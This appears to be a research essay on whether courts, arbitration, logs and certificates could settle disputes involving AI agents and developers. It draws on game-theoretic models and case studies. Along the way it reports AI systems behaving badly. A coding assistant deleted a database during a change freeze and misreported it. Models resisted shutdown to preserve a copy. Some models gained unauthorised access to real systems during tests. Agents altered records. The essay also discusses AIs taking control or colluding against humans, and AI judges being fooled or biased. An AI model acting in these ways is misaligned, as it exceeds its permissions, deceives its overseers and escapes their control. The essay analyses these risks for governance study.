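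A party can also stop needing a court, even without any threat of war. In the law merchant example, the loser pays a judgment if it costs less than the future trade that a clean record makes possible. With δ at 0.9, that trade is worth 6.03, slightly more than the 6 the loser has to pay. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in each round that the trader stops needing the others, perhaps because it can make everything it used to buy. A clean record would then be worthless to it, so its effective δ falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The most it will pay falls to 0.67 × 0.81/0.19, or about 2.9, so it will not pay 6, and no smaller award would deter cheating.

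| Chance per round of no longer needing the others | Most the loser will pay if δ = 0.9 | Most the loser will pay if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.03 | 66.3 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 33.0 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 5.5 |

Even a very patient trader does not reach 6 when the chance is 10 per cent. Frequent dealing helps less than it might seem, even though it makes the chance per deal tiny. For a firm that trades every day, a 10 per cent chance per year of becoming independent still halves the largest award it will pay, from about six years' profit to about three.

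The trader's partners can do the same calculation. If they expect it to eventually refuse to pay, they will stop trusting it now, and cooperation may end long before the trader becomes independent. A party that expects to pull ahead therefore has a strong reason to hide that expectation.

### Will there be several powerful AI systems to judge?

A court needs at least two parties that have something to lose. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems smarter than humans would have something to lose, or that humans would benefit if they did.

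One system might make a breakthrough first and use its lead to control the world, which the essay calls plausible but hard to predict. The chance of that system no longer needing the others would then be 100 per cent, and no award would be worth paying. The essay also treats copies that work towards the same end as a single AI. This matters for a court that relies on a boycott, because a thousand trading agents that share one goal have no reason to shun one of their own for cheating an outsider, even if they look like independent traders.

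Several AI systems might also merge, or build a joint successor to represent all their goals. They would still have to agree on its design and check that nobody had tampered with it. A judge could help with disputes at that stage, though systems that could inspect each other's minds might not need one. Once merged, they would have no disputes left with each other, and humans would be dealing with a single powerful party.

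AI systems might also set up courts and property rights among themselves and leave humans out. The essay argues that an AI which robbed humans might not get a bad name among other AIs, because they could treat the theft as no sign of how it would treat them, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. AIs might also have ways of proving their honesty to one another that humans could not use or check. The essay compares laws that protect human property in such a world to laws that put mice in charge of a city's human residents, which would not last.

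One reply is that even the stronger side loses something by taking things by force. In Goldstein's bargaining model, suppose an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of what the two sides are fighting over. War is then worth 72 per cent of the total to the system and 8 per cent to humans, so both prefer any settlement that leaves humans with between 8 and 28 per cent. But this range shrinks quickly as the system gets stronger. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.1 per cent, the range is between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. The reply therefore works only while humans can still do serious damage.

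A second reply is that early commitments may shape later ones. In the law merchant model, traders boycott a defaulter, whoever the victim was, because they expect one another to do so. If AI systems began by trading under rules that also protected humans, a system that ignored a judgment won by a human might lose business with other AIs. Ending that protection would require many systems to change their expectations together, and a weaker AI might worry that it would lose protection next.

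It would not be a safe plan to rely on expectations alone, because systems that communicate well could agree to change them.

 

The six-month notice clause kept the United States under the court's jurisdiction in the Nicaragua case, but the country then gave notice and left six months later. A notice period protects the other parties only if the balance of power changes little before the period ends. Mechanisms that carry out rulings automatically could bind a party for longer, as long as it cannot disable them as it grows stronger.

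### Why the gap between developers matters

A court for developers also depends on how far ahead the strongest developer is. If one developer leads by a wide margin, its customers have no comparable alternative, so it can defy a ruling and lose little business.

Small capability gaps between developers' models make a court more workable in one way, because customers can leave a developer that defies a ruling for a nearly equal substitute. But they make exclusion a weaker penalty for the users of AI, since a firm that loses access to one developer's model for ignoring an arbitration award can switch to another's. These gaps may also be hard to see from outside, because a developer can hold back its strongest models.

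AI-assisted research could widen the gaps. If a leader is three months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival does not, a year later it will be 15 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. If both double their pace, the rival will reach the leader's present level in six weeks instead of three months, and the leader will not pull further ahead.

In the first case, the leader becomes more likely to stop needing the others, which lowers the largest award it would pay. Before relying on a developer's promises, rivals would want to know how soon that developer might stop needing them, but developers have commercial reasons to keep the evidence about this private.

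## Finding the facts when the parties are AI systems

The law merchant model assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. A real tribunal hearing a dispute between AI agents has to establish which agent acted, whom it acted for, what it did, and whether that broke the agreement. The parties hold most of the evidence, and a guilty party has good reason to hide or change it.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

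*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity links an act to the person or company behind the agent. *Thick* identity identifies the agent itself, as a unit with stable goals that a penalty could influence. Thin identity is enough for Harrow and Castell, because any award is against a company. A tribunal needs thick identity when an AI system acts for itself, or when its principal could not reasonably have prevented what it did.

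Even thin identity can be hard to establish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up the home network. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from several other companies. Three months later, investigators arrive because the new setup has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

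Thick identity is even harder to establish, because an AI agent has no body to mark where it begins and ends. Someone may copy only its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, or also its instructions and memory. A developer can replace its parts one at a time until nothing original remains. If an agent owes money under an award and then splits in two or merges with another, a tribunal has to decide which agent or agents now owe the money.

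Arbel and colleagues use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the answer matters. Whenever Betty misbehaves, the authorities punish Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, she has no reason to stop. But if the twins want the same thing and do not mind which of them gets it, Anna will confess to everything and hand her property to Betty before a court can seize it. A court should treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second. Likewise, penalising one copy of an AI system achieves little if the other copies share its goal and can keep pursuing it.

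There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments in which Palisade Research, a safety research group, tested whether models would resist shutdown. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them the machine held their only copy. This suggests some models behave as if a surviving copy matters to them. But one model became less resistant after a small change of wording, so a tribunal could not rely much on such tests.

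Arbel and colleagues would avoid the problem by creating a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. The company would act by presenting a digital certificate and pay awards from its own assets, so a tribunal would not need to know which copy had approved a contract. The systems in charge would guard the certificate, because an agent with other goals could use it to spend the company's money. This should work well for contracts, which would not be valid without the certificate, but not for acts that don't require one, such as breaking into a network.

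### What identifiers and certificates can prove

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes several tools for linking agents to the people responsible for them. *Identity binding* verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent. A *certificate* attests to a fact about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent, and can link that copy to its certificates and to the agent that created it. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's or company's name confidential unless a dispute arises.

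A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Someone can also steal an agent's ID.

Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet, and that there is no reliable way to tell everyone when a credential stops being valid. They report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind them. If a hundred agents support Harrow's version of events, they may all belong to Harrow.

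Even a valid certificate does not show that the principal authorised a particular act. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent, which checked the limit only at the start, then agrees to a price above $10,000. The tribunal needs to know what the principal had authorised when the agent acted. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) identifies a related gap in systems for AI shopping agents, where a signed order does not show that the goods match the customer's request.

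### Why an agent's own account is not enough

An AI agent may give a false answer when asked what it did. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly claimed that nobody could recover the data.

An agent can also give a false account without lying. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that some of them had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the models believed this. A model that sincerely reported attacking a simulated company would have been mistaken.

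The public learned of these incidents at least three months after the earliest one. Anthropic found them by searching its own transcripts, which no outside tribunal could have done without its help. Anthropic later said that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and published a transcript for others to analyse. Outsiders can check that transcript, but they must rely on the company's account of records it has not released. Concealment is a real possibility, since Anthropic has separately published case studies of tests in which agents altered records and mislabelled a transcript.

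### What a log can prove

The record of an agent's work usually comes from its *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Cryptography does not guarantee that a log is accurate. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone with a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint can detect later changes to the log. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check all 28 times because the entries were false from the start. Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out some of the model's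 messages in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

A second, independent record worked much better. The researchers kept their own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's record. The comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

In a real dispute, someone the accused party doesn't control would have to keep that second record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) notes that in several schemes for signed receipts, the agent's own operator controls the signing key. It proposes that the receiver sign for the action instead, so Castell would sign for the data that Harrow sends. This is better, but Castell is also a party to the dispute and could refuse to sign. A messaging service that neither company controls would be a better choice to keep the record.

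The type of record also matters. Suppose Castell denies receiving a notice from Harrow. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) explains that a log of sent messages cannot show whether a message arrived, so the tribunal would need a receipt signed by the receiver.

### Whether the act broke the agreement

A tribunal can check whether a promise was kept only if it knows what would count as breaking it. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that, before anyone looks at the evidence, an organisation should settle the exact rule, the actions and dates it covers, which records would decide the matter and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. The verdict can be that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it undecidable.

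Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no matching record. If the server's log is complete, the missing record contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the server had lost its log for the relevant hour, so the records can't show whether permission was given. A third email appears in the mail system but not in the agent's signed log, though a person may have sent it from the same account.

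The agent's own log can never be enough to establish such a claim, although one proven exception would disprove it. To prove this, Zhao and colleagues compare two possible histories. In one, every email had permission. In the other, the agent also sent an email without permission and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so a judge who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in each, and a verdict that the firm kept its promise would be wrong in the second.

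Harrow has this problem with Castell's claims records. One surviving file would prove that Harrow failed to delete them, but Harrow cannot use its own logs to show that no copy remains.

### One design, step by step

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, combine identities, logs and arbitration in one system.

1. **Identity.** A certificate authority gives each agent a certificate tied to a private signing key.
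2. **Recording.** The agent signs records of its instructions, responses, tool use and results, and sends them to a database that a regulator or group of regulators runs.
3. **Anchoring.** The system collects 128 records, checks their signatures and condenses them into one short fingerprint. It stores the fingerprint on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, which only authorised organisations can join.
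4. **Judgment.** When a dispute arises, software retrieves the relevant records and checks them against the fingerprint. It then compares them with a list of rules, such as a ban on unauthorised tools.
5. **Penalty.** A program on the blockchain checks the submitted outcome, records it and can restrict the agent's permissions or take money it has deposited.

This would prevent Harrow or Castell from rewriting an old record after the dispute began. But if Harrow's agent signs a false statement that it has deleted the data, the system will preserve the false statement. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of signatures. The design also penalises agents that fail to submit records, but only if someone knows that a record is missing.

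The design also assumes that the certificate authority does not give one company hundreds of apparently independent agents, and that the regulator does not drop or change records before anchoring them. It assumes too that software can apply the rules, which is reasonable for a list of permitted tools but less so for deciding whether two messages contradict each other. Harrow and Castell, for example, counted the same ninety days from different transfers, and a program would have to adopt one of their readings.

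In tests, half of the full batches reached the blockchain within 174 milliseconds and 99 per cent within 323. These times are for storing evidence, not for judging a case. Hu and colleagues also tested how well the system detected attacks, but not how often its arbitration reached the right result.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) is more cautious about automatic decisions. Its system grades receipts by source and sends a claim to arbitration if the receipt depends only on the signing key of the software that carried out the action. This seems better for large claims, because whoever controls the key can sign a false receipt.

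### What mistakes cost

When evidence is missing, a tribunal still has to decide who loses. If it gives the benefit of the doubt to the firm that should have kept the log, guilty firms will have a reason to destroy their logs, but if it rules against that firm, an honest firm whose disk failed may have to pay.

The law merchant model can show how much such mistakes matter. Suppose the tribunal wrongly clears a cheat with probability μ and wrongly condemns an honest party with probability ε, and that somebody challenges every honest party. An honest trader then earns 1 − Q − εf(J) from a deal, where f(J) is what an award costs the loser. A cheat earns α − Q − (1 − μ)f(J). Honesty pays at least as well if

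(1 − μ − ε)f(J) ≥ α − 1.

If μ is 0.2, ε is 0.1 and cheating brings an extra 6, the penalty must be at least 6/0.7, or about 8.6. In the base example a loser would pay no more than 6.03, so the tribunal cannot deter cheating.

Wrongful condemnations also reduce what a loser will pay, because a clean record is worth less to a trader who expects to lose some later cases unfairly. Each future deal is worth 1 − Q − εf(J) instead of 1 − Q. When ε is 0.1, the most a loser will pay falls from 6.03 to about 3.2. Even an infinitely patient trader would not pay more than 6.7, because with a larger penalty an honest trader would lose money on the average deal.

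Dai and colleagues also asked three AI models and a panel of people to spot altered records without a second record for comparison, and the results give some idea of what error rates to expect. The table is calculated as if a tribunal misjudged breaches as often as each model and the panel misjudged records. It uses a δ of 0.99, at which a loser would pay up to 66.3 if the tribunal never condemned an honest party.

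| Method | Altered records caught | Clean records wrongly flagged | Penalty needed | Most the loser would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a second record | 97% | 0% | 6.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 20.7 | 3.2 |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 22.2 | 6.1 |

Deterrence works only in the first row. The comparison is rough, because the second-record figures come from a different set of runs and cheating differs from altering a record. But the gap is large, which suggests that a tribunal would gain more from a second record than from a smarter judge. Gemini caught far more alterations than Claude, but it also flagged so many unaltered records that a trader would have little reason to stay in the market and pay.

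The assumption that every honest party faces a complaint is pessimistic. In the base example a complaint costs 3, and a baseless one has only a one-in-ten chance of winning about 4.3, so it would not be worth making. If nobody made baseless complaints, ε would not matter and the penalty needed would fall from 8.6 to 7.5. But AI could make complaints almost free, and the tribunal might then need to charge a fee to discourage baseless ones.

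### Evidence that a party will not reveal

A developer may not want a rival to see its logs, and a state may refuse to disclose anything about its military systems. The tribunal then needs a way to answer the disputed question without exposing the rest of that information.

As a precaution, each party can deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, or of a model's weights, before any dispute. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents. If a dispute arises, a neutral expert can examine the originals in private and check that they match. Hu and colleagues use a version of this, keeping sensitive evidence in private storage and only its fingerprint on the shared ledger. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since the deposit, but not that the records were true or that the developer was using that model.

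An auditor also needs to know whether any records are missing. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, listed 30 tasks for AI agents before running them, required a signed receipt for each, and encrypted the private evidence in a way that let an auditor read it. When they withheld one receipt, the check reported that the records could not be confirmed as complete. When they withheld all the private evidence, the check could still account for every task but could not confirm the economic claims. The method cannot detect the omission of a task that was never on the original list.

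For some questions, the tribunal may not need to see the evidence. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough money without revealing its balance. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data, could extend this to some computations by AI models. Hu and colleagues leave this extension to future work, along with special hardware that can confirm which program it ran. These methods suit precise questions, such as whether a payment exceeded a limit, but are much less useful for deciding whether a developer took reasonable care.

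Model weights are hard to use as evidence even when the developer hands them over, because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, researchers understand very little of what the numbers mean. An expert could instead run the model in a secure facility and test its behaviour. Reid and colleagues explain that one example proves that a system has an ability, but no practical number of tests can prove that it lacks one, especially if the system has a reason to hide it. A tribunal could therefore catch a developer whose model still has a forbidden ability more easily than it could clear one who has removed the ability.

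If a party refuses to cooperate, the tribunal can treat the refusal as evidence against it. This encourages innocent parties to open their records, but the tribunal may also rule against an innocent party that is protecting a legitimate secret. Parties could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on which experts may see what.

Computing records may be the hardest to check. Suppose two states agree to limit how much computing power they use to train any one AI system. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company can provide an independent record of their use. A state that owns its chips, data centres and power stations may control every record. The records from its declared sites would look the same whether or not it also had a secret site, as with the missing email in the proof by Zhao and colleagues. Other states could look for signs of one, such as unusual electricity use or chip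 purchases. These might justify an inspection, but the state could refuse to let inspectors in.

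## How judges are chosen, influenced and captured

Good evidence helps little if the judge wants one side to win. *Capture* means that a party with an interest in an adjudicator's rulings controls or improperly influences the adjudicator. A party can do this by controlling the judge's appointment, by offering money or making threats during the case, or by training the judge if it is an AI model.

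### What each way of appointing judges rewards

Suppose Harrow and Castell cannot agree on who broke the data agreement and look for a single arbitrator. They may still agree on whom to choose, because they only need to believe that the person is neutral and competent. An arbitrator who hopes to work for both companies again has a reason to treat both fairly. States have often relied on this incentive. Tsar Alexander of Russia settled a dispute between Britain and the United States over the treaty that ended the War of 1812, and he had to keep dealing with both countries afterwards.

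If the companies can't find such a person, each can pick one arbitrator and let those two pick a third. Each company expects its own arbitrator to be sympathetic, so the third usually decides the case. In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, Posner and Yoo (2005) argue that each company must then rely on its own arbitrator, who may be careless, outwitted or bought, to choose a neutral colleague. Posner and Yoo therefore expect losers to obey a single arbitrator more often than a panel of three, other things being equal.

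An outside appointer prevents a party from stalling by refusing to agree on judges. At the World Trade Organization, the Director-General can name the panel if the two states cannot agree. But the panel's members then have a reason to please the appointer, and a party that cannot influence the judges may try to influence the appointer.

In a standing court, the parties do not choose most of the judges. The United Nations General Assembly and Security Council elect the 15 judges of the International Court of Justice for nine-year terms. A judge can rule against any one state without losing work, but needs the support of many governments to win a second term. If a state in a case has no judge of its own nationality on the bench, it may appoint a judge for that case.

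Judges who depend on the parties are most at risk of capture when one party goes to arbitration far more often than the other. If a developer has 50 disputes a year, each against a different small firm, an arbitrator who rules against the developer may lose dozens of future appointments, while one who rules against a small firm loses almost nothing. Posner and Yoo answer that weaker parties will refuse an arbitrator known to favour the strong. This protects the small firm only if it can find out how the arbitrator has ruled before and is free to refuse. Arbitration is often private, and the developer's standard contract may already specify who appoints the arbitrator.

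### Should judges depend on the parties?

Posner and Yoo argue that independence makes a court less likely to succeed in disputes between states, whereas many international lawyers regard it as a condition of success. They call a tribunal *dependent* if the parties appoint its members for a single dispute, and *independent* if its judges serve fixed terms and can hear a case without new consent from the parties. Dependent judges who want more work have to choose an outcome that both states would prefer to a breakdown. Independent judges can follow their own ideals or the interests of other states, and the losing state may then ignore the ruling. Posner and Yoo think independence works for national judges because police enforce their rulings and legislatures correct their mistakes.

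Posner and Yoo's most direct evidence comes from the International Court of Justice, whose dependence varies with how a case reaches it.

| How the states had consented | Judgments obeyed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| By special agreement, after the dispute arose | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| Through a clause in a treaty | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| By accepting the Court's general jurisdiction | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Their theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if the judges' incentives made no difference. Two states that sign a special agreement have already decided that they want the dispute settled, whereas a state sued under its general acceptance may not have wanted this. The numbers are also so small that the rate in the last row would have been 70 per cent if three more losing states had obeyed.

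Their figures for arbitration are also uncertain because the records are incomplete. They found 467 arbitrations between states from 1794 to 1989, but their source recorded what the loser did in only 220. Losers obeyed in 206 of those, or 94 per cent. If losers disobeyed in all 247 unrecorded cases, the rate would be 44 per cent.

Another of their examples is the tribunal that Iran and the United States set up in 1981 to settle claims arising from the Iranian Revolution. Each country appointed three judges, and those six chose three more. The tribunal dealt with nearly all of about 3,900 claims, and compliance was high. But the United States had placed some of Iran's frozen assets in a foreign bank, with instructions to pay awards from them. American claimants could therefore collect without relying on Iran's goodwill, so the case is weak evidence about whether parties obey rulings that no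 one enforces.

Trade disputes allow a cleaner comparison because the subject stayed much the same while the judges became more independent. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a losing state could block the adoption of a ruling against it. The World Trade Organization removed that veto and added a standing appeals body. Losing states fully complied in 54 per cent of 68 cases under the old system between 1980 and 1994, and in 73 per cent of 41 cases under the new one up to 2000. The difference was not statistically significant, so it isn't clear whether independence helped or hurt compliance.

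Posner and Yoo set this example aside when they argue for their stronger claim, that independence makes tribunals less effective. They also exclude the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights, on the grounds that European states form a political community that other states lack. Both courts are independent and have compliance rates of about 80 per cent, so excluding them, though defensible, removes two of the best counterexamples. In an earlier draft of the article, *A Theory of International Adjudication*, Posner and Yoo conceded that selection effects and other problems of method made a firm conclusion impossible.

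In *Why States Create International Tribunals*, Helfer and Slaughter (2005) reply that states behave as if independence were useful to them. They list 15 international courts that Posner and Yoo left out, 13 of them permanent, with tenured judges and compulsory jurisdiction. By one count they cite, international courts heard 14,946 of their 18,277 cases in the 13 years to 2002. But much of that growth came from the two European courts, and heavy use does not show that losers obey. Helfer and Slaughter add that Posner and Yoo ignore other factors in a court's success, such as whether private people can bring cases and whether domestic groups press their government to comply.

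Helfer and Slaughter mainly argue that agreeing to a judge beforehand does little to make a state's promises believable if the state can put pressure on that judge once a dispute begins. For example, if a large developer could later pressure the judge, having that judge would not persuade Harrow to sell the developer its records more cheaply. Helfer and Slaughter expect states to want independent judges most when an agreement demands large changes in behaviour, protects a shared resource, or gives rights to private parties. They favour what they call *constrained independence*, in which states limit judges through the design of the court and through political pressure, and judges also answer to the standards of their profession.

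The law merchant model suggests when each side is right. In the base example, an award had to be at least 6 to deter cheating, but a loser with a 10 per cent chance per round of no longer needing the other traders would pay only 2.9. A dependent judge who wanted to be obeyed would then award 2.9 or less, and would have a perfect compliance record while deterring nobody. An independent judge would award 6, but the loser would refuse to pay, so cheating would not be deterred either. If δ is 0.99 and the loser will always need the other traders, the loser would pay up to 66.3. An independent judge can then award enough to deter cheating and still be obeyed, while a strong party would press a dependent judge to award less than 6. Independence is therefore most valuable when the loser has a lot to lose by defying the court, but it cannot make a loser with little to lose pay enough to deter cheating.

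### How judges vote when their own country is in court

Independent judges may still favour the governments that nominated them. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found that the Court's judges voted for their home state about 90 per cent of the time when it was a party. The judges also favoured states about as wealthy as their own.

The votes do not show that governments told the judges what to do, though the effect on the losing side is the same either way. A judge may share a country's legal training and view of the world, and a state that appoints a judge for one case can choose somebody who already agrees with it.

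Home-state bias does limited damage if each side has its own judge. Suppose each state adds one judge to the regular 15, and each added judge always votes for the state that appointed them. Those two votes cancel out, and the winner still needs eight of the other 15.

A shared outlook among the remaining judges does more harm. If four of the 15 always favour one side, that side needs only four votes from the other 11, while its opponent needs eight. Even if each of the 11 is equally likely to vote either way, the favoured side wins 89 per cent of the time. More recent evidence suggests that judges do form such groups. *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre, 2025) analysed split decisions up to January 2023 and found that judges divide along similar lines to their home states in the UN General Assembly. Because the analysis excludes unanimous rulings, it shows how judges split when they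 disagree, but not how often politics decides a case.

### Why a trader would refuse to pay a corrupt judge

In the basic model, the judge, called the law merchant, is honest. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a law merchant who demands a bribe from an innocent trader and threatens to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid judgment. They assume that the law merchant will carry out the threat if the trader doesn't pay, and that the victim cannot warn anyone.

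Traders can still resist if each expects that paying once will lead to further demands. A trader who has never paid refuses, skips the query and loses that round's trade, but deals normally again in the next round. A trader who has paid before faces a demand in every round for α − Q, the whole gain from making a query and cheating a partner, so the judge takes all of that trader's future profit.

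Now consider a trader facing a first demand, for a bribe of B. Paying it destroys the trader's future, so the trader might as well cheat the current partner and ignore the judgment that follows. That brings α − Q − B now and nothing later. Refusing brings nothing now and 1 − Q in every later round. The trader refuses if

α − Q − B ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

For the trader to refuse even a tiny bribe, this must hold when B is almost zero. Rearranging it then gives the condition in the paper, which applies in addition to the law merchant condition:

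α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

The judge, expecting a refusal and the loss of a fee, makes no demand.

The base example narrowly fails this test. With α at 7, Q at 0.33 and δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 6.36, so a trader would pay a bribe of up to 0.64 and then cheat. Raising δ to 0.91 fixes this. The other two sets of sample values in the 1990 paper also satisfy the law merchant condition but fail this one. In all three, a small increase in the value of future trade, at most the net profit from a single deal, would be enough to prevent this kind of extortion.

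It depends heavily on everyone refusing to pay, because a few frightened traders could be enough to corrupt the judge. If the judge keeps the whole query fee of 0.33 and demands a bribe of 3, the demand is profitable on average when more than about one trader in ten pays, even without counting later bribes from those who paid.

Milgrom and colleagues leave open a harder case, in which a cheat pays the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. The cheat and the judge both gain from this deal, whereas a trader who pays an extorting judge loses. With a clean record, the cheat can take 6.67 from the next partner, refuse to pay again, and share the money with a judge who would otherwise earn at most 0.33 from the trader's query. A future partner who knows nothing about the deal bears the loss.

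A public register would make it harder to hide a judgment, because the victim who won it could check that it was listed. This protects traders only if victims keep checking after they have given up hope of payment, and if the judge cannot show different versions of the register to different people.

### Two scandals, and how they came to light

In 2009 Croatia and Slovenia agreed to let five arbitrators settle their land and sea border. Each country appointed one, and they chose the other three together from a list that the European Commission had drawn up. In July 2015, newspapers in Croatia and Serbia published intercepted telephone calls between Jernej Sekolec, the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed, and Simona Drenik, an official representing Slovenia in the case. Sekolec had told Drenik about the arbitrators' confidential discussions, and the two had talked about how to put further arguments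 to the other arbitrators.

Both resigned within days. Croatia's parliament voted unanimously to leave the arbitration, and Croatia's appointed arbitrator also resigned. The tribunal's president filled the two vacancies with a Norwegian and a Swiss lawyer. In June 2016 the new panel held that Slovenia had broken the arbitration agreement, but that Croatia was not entitled to end the agreement because replacing the arbitrators had remedied the breach. The panel drew the border a year later, and Croatia rejected the award.

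Replacing the arbitrators may have made the panel fair again, but Croatia did not return to the arbitration. A party that expects to lose has a strong incentive to treat a scandal as grounds for leaving, so a small act of misconduct can hurt the side it was meant to help.

In the second scandal, one party corrupted an official on the other side. Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, signed a contract in 2010 to process natural gas for Nigeria. The project collapsed before P&ID built the plant, and the company went to arbitration in London. Each side picked one arbitrator, and a chairman completed the panel of three. The panel held Nigeria liable, and in 2017 a majority awarded P&ID $6.6 billion, which grew to about $11 billion with interest.

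In October 2023 Mr Justice Robin Knowles of the High Court in London found that P&ID had obtained its awards by fraud. The company had bribed Grace Taiga, a lawyer at Nigeria's petroleum ministry, when it won the contract, and kept paying her during the arbitration to buy her silence. It had also relied on evidence it knew to be false, and had kept and used confidential documents from Nigeria's legal team. The court set the awards aside that December.

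The judge did not find that the arbitrators had taken part in the fraud. They were experienced lawyers who decided the case on what the two sides presented, and P&ID had undermined Nigeria's side. Choosing better arbitrators would not have solved this. An AI agent could fail its principal in the same way if an opponent secretly influenced it, and an honest judge would see only a weak defence.

Neither tribunal discovered the misconduct itself. In the first case, somebody tapped a telephone. In the second, Nigeria used American courts to obtain bank records, and a London judge let it challenge the awards years after the usual 28-day deadline. A tribunal for powerful AI systems might not have the support of courts that can order banks to hand over records. It would need its own power to investigate payments and private contacts, and the parties would have to grant that power in advance.

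### How AI judges go wrong

Some arbitration bodies have begun to offer AI arbitrators for commercial cases, and human judges would be too slow for AI agents that make thousands of deals a day. An AI model has no salary to protect or family to threaten, but the company that runs it has revenue to protect, so the reasoning about bribes applies to that company. The developer could also train a bias into the model before any dispute arises.

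Some of the evidence on AI judges is encouraging. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, the opposite of the result for the human judges. A judge that follows precedent is easier to predict, which helps parties settle, but it may also apply a rule where an experienced judge would see a reason not to.

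Models also tend to prefer their own answers, which may reflect bias or may be because a good model's answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming whose answers could be checked. Much of the preference was deserved, but models also favoured their own answers when those were wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but showed this bias more markedly. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

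The preference extends to similar models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that tend to make the same mistakes as the judge. A judge from a third developer might therefore favour the party whose agent is more similar to it. The judges in these experiments scored answers to test questions. The effect could be weaker in a legal dispute, because the judge has evidence from outside the parties' own statements, or stronger, because there is often no checkable answer.

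AI judges can be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that leading models asked to check a response against a correct answer sometimes accepted responses that contained no answer. Further training made one judge much more resistant. A tribunal would have to keep retraining its AI judges, because a party with a lot at stake will look for untested weaknesses.

Newer models still differ enough that the choice of judge can decide a case. In tests by Dai and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more likely than Claude Sonnet 5 to say a record had been altered, whether or not it had. A firm that had falsified its logs, or an honest one that feared a false accusation, would therefore ask for Claude, while its opponent would ask for Gemini.

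### Why copies do not make a panel

Panels reduce mistakes because a majority can outvote a judge who is wrong. Suppose three judges each decide 20 per cent of cases wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two err or if all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

If three judges each err in 20 per cent of cases, independently of one another, a panel that decides by majority errs in 10.4 per cent. If the judges are identical copies that always reach the same verdict, the panel still errs in 20 per cent. Running the same model several times can remove random variation between its answers, but not the mistakes it makes consistently.

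Different models fall between these extremes. The last column of the table shows the result if the judges think alike in half the cases and err independently in the other half.

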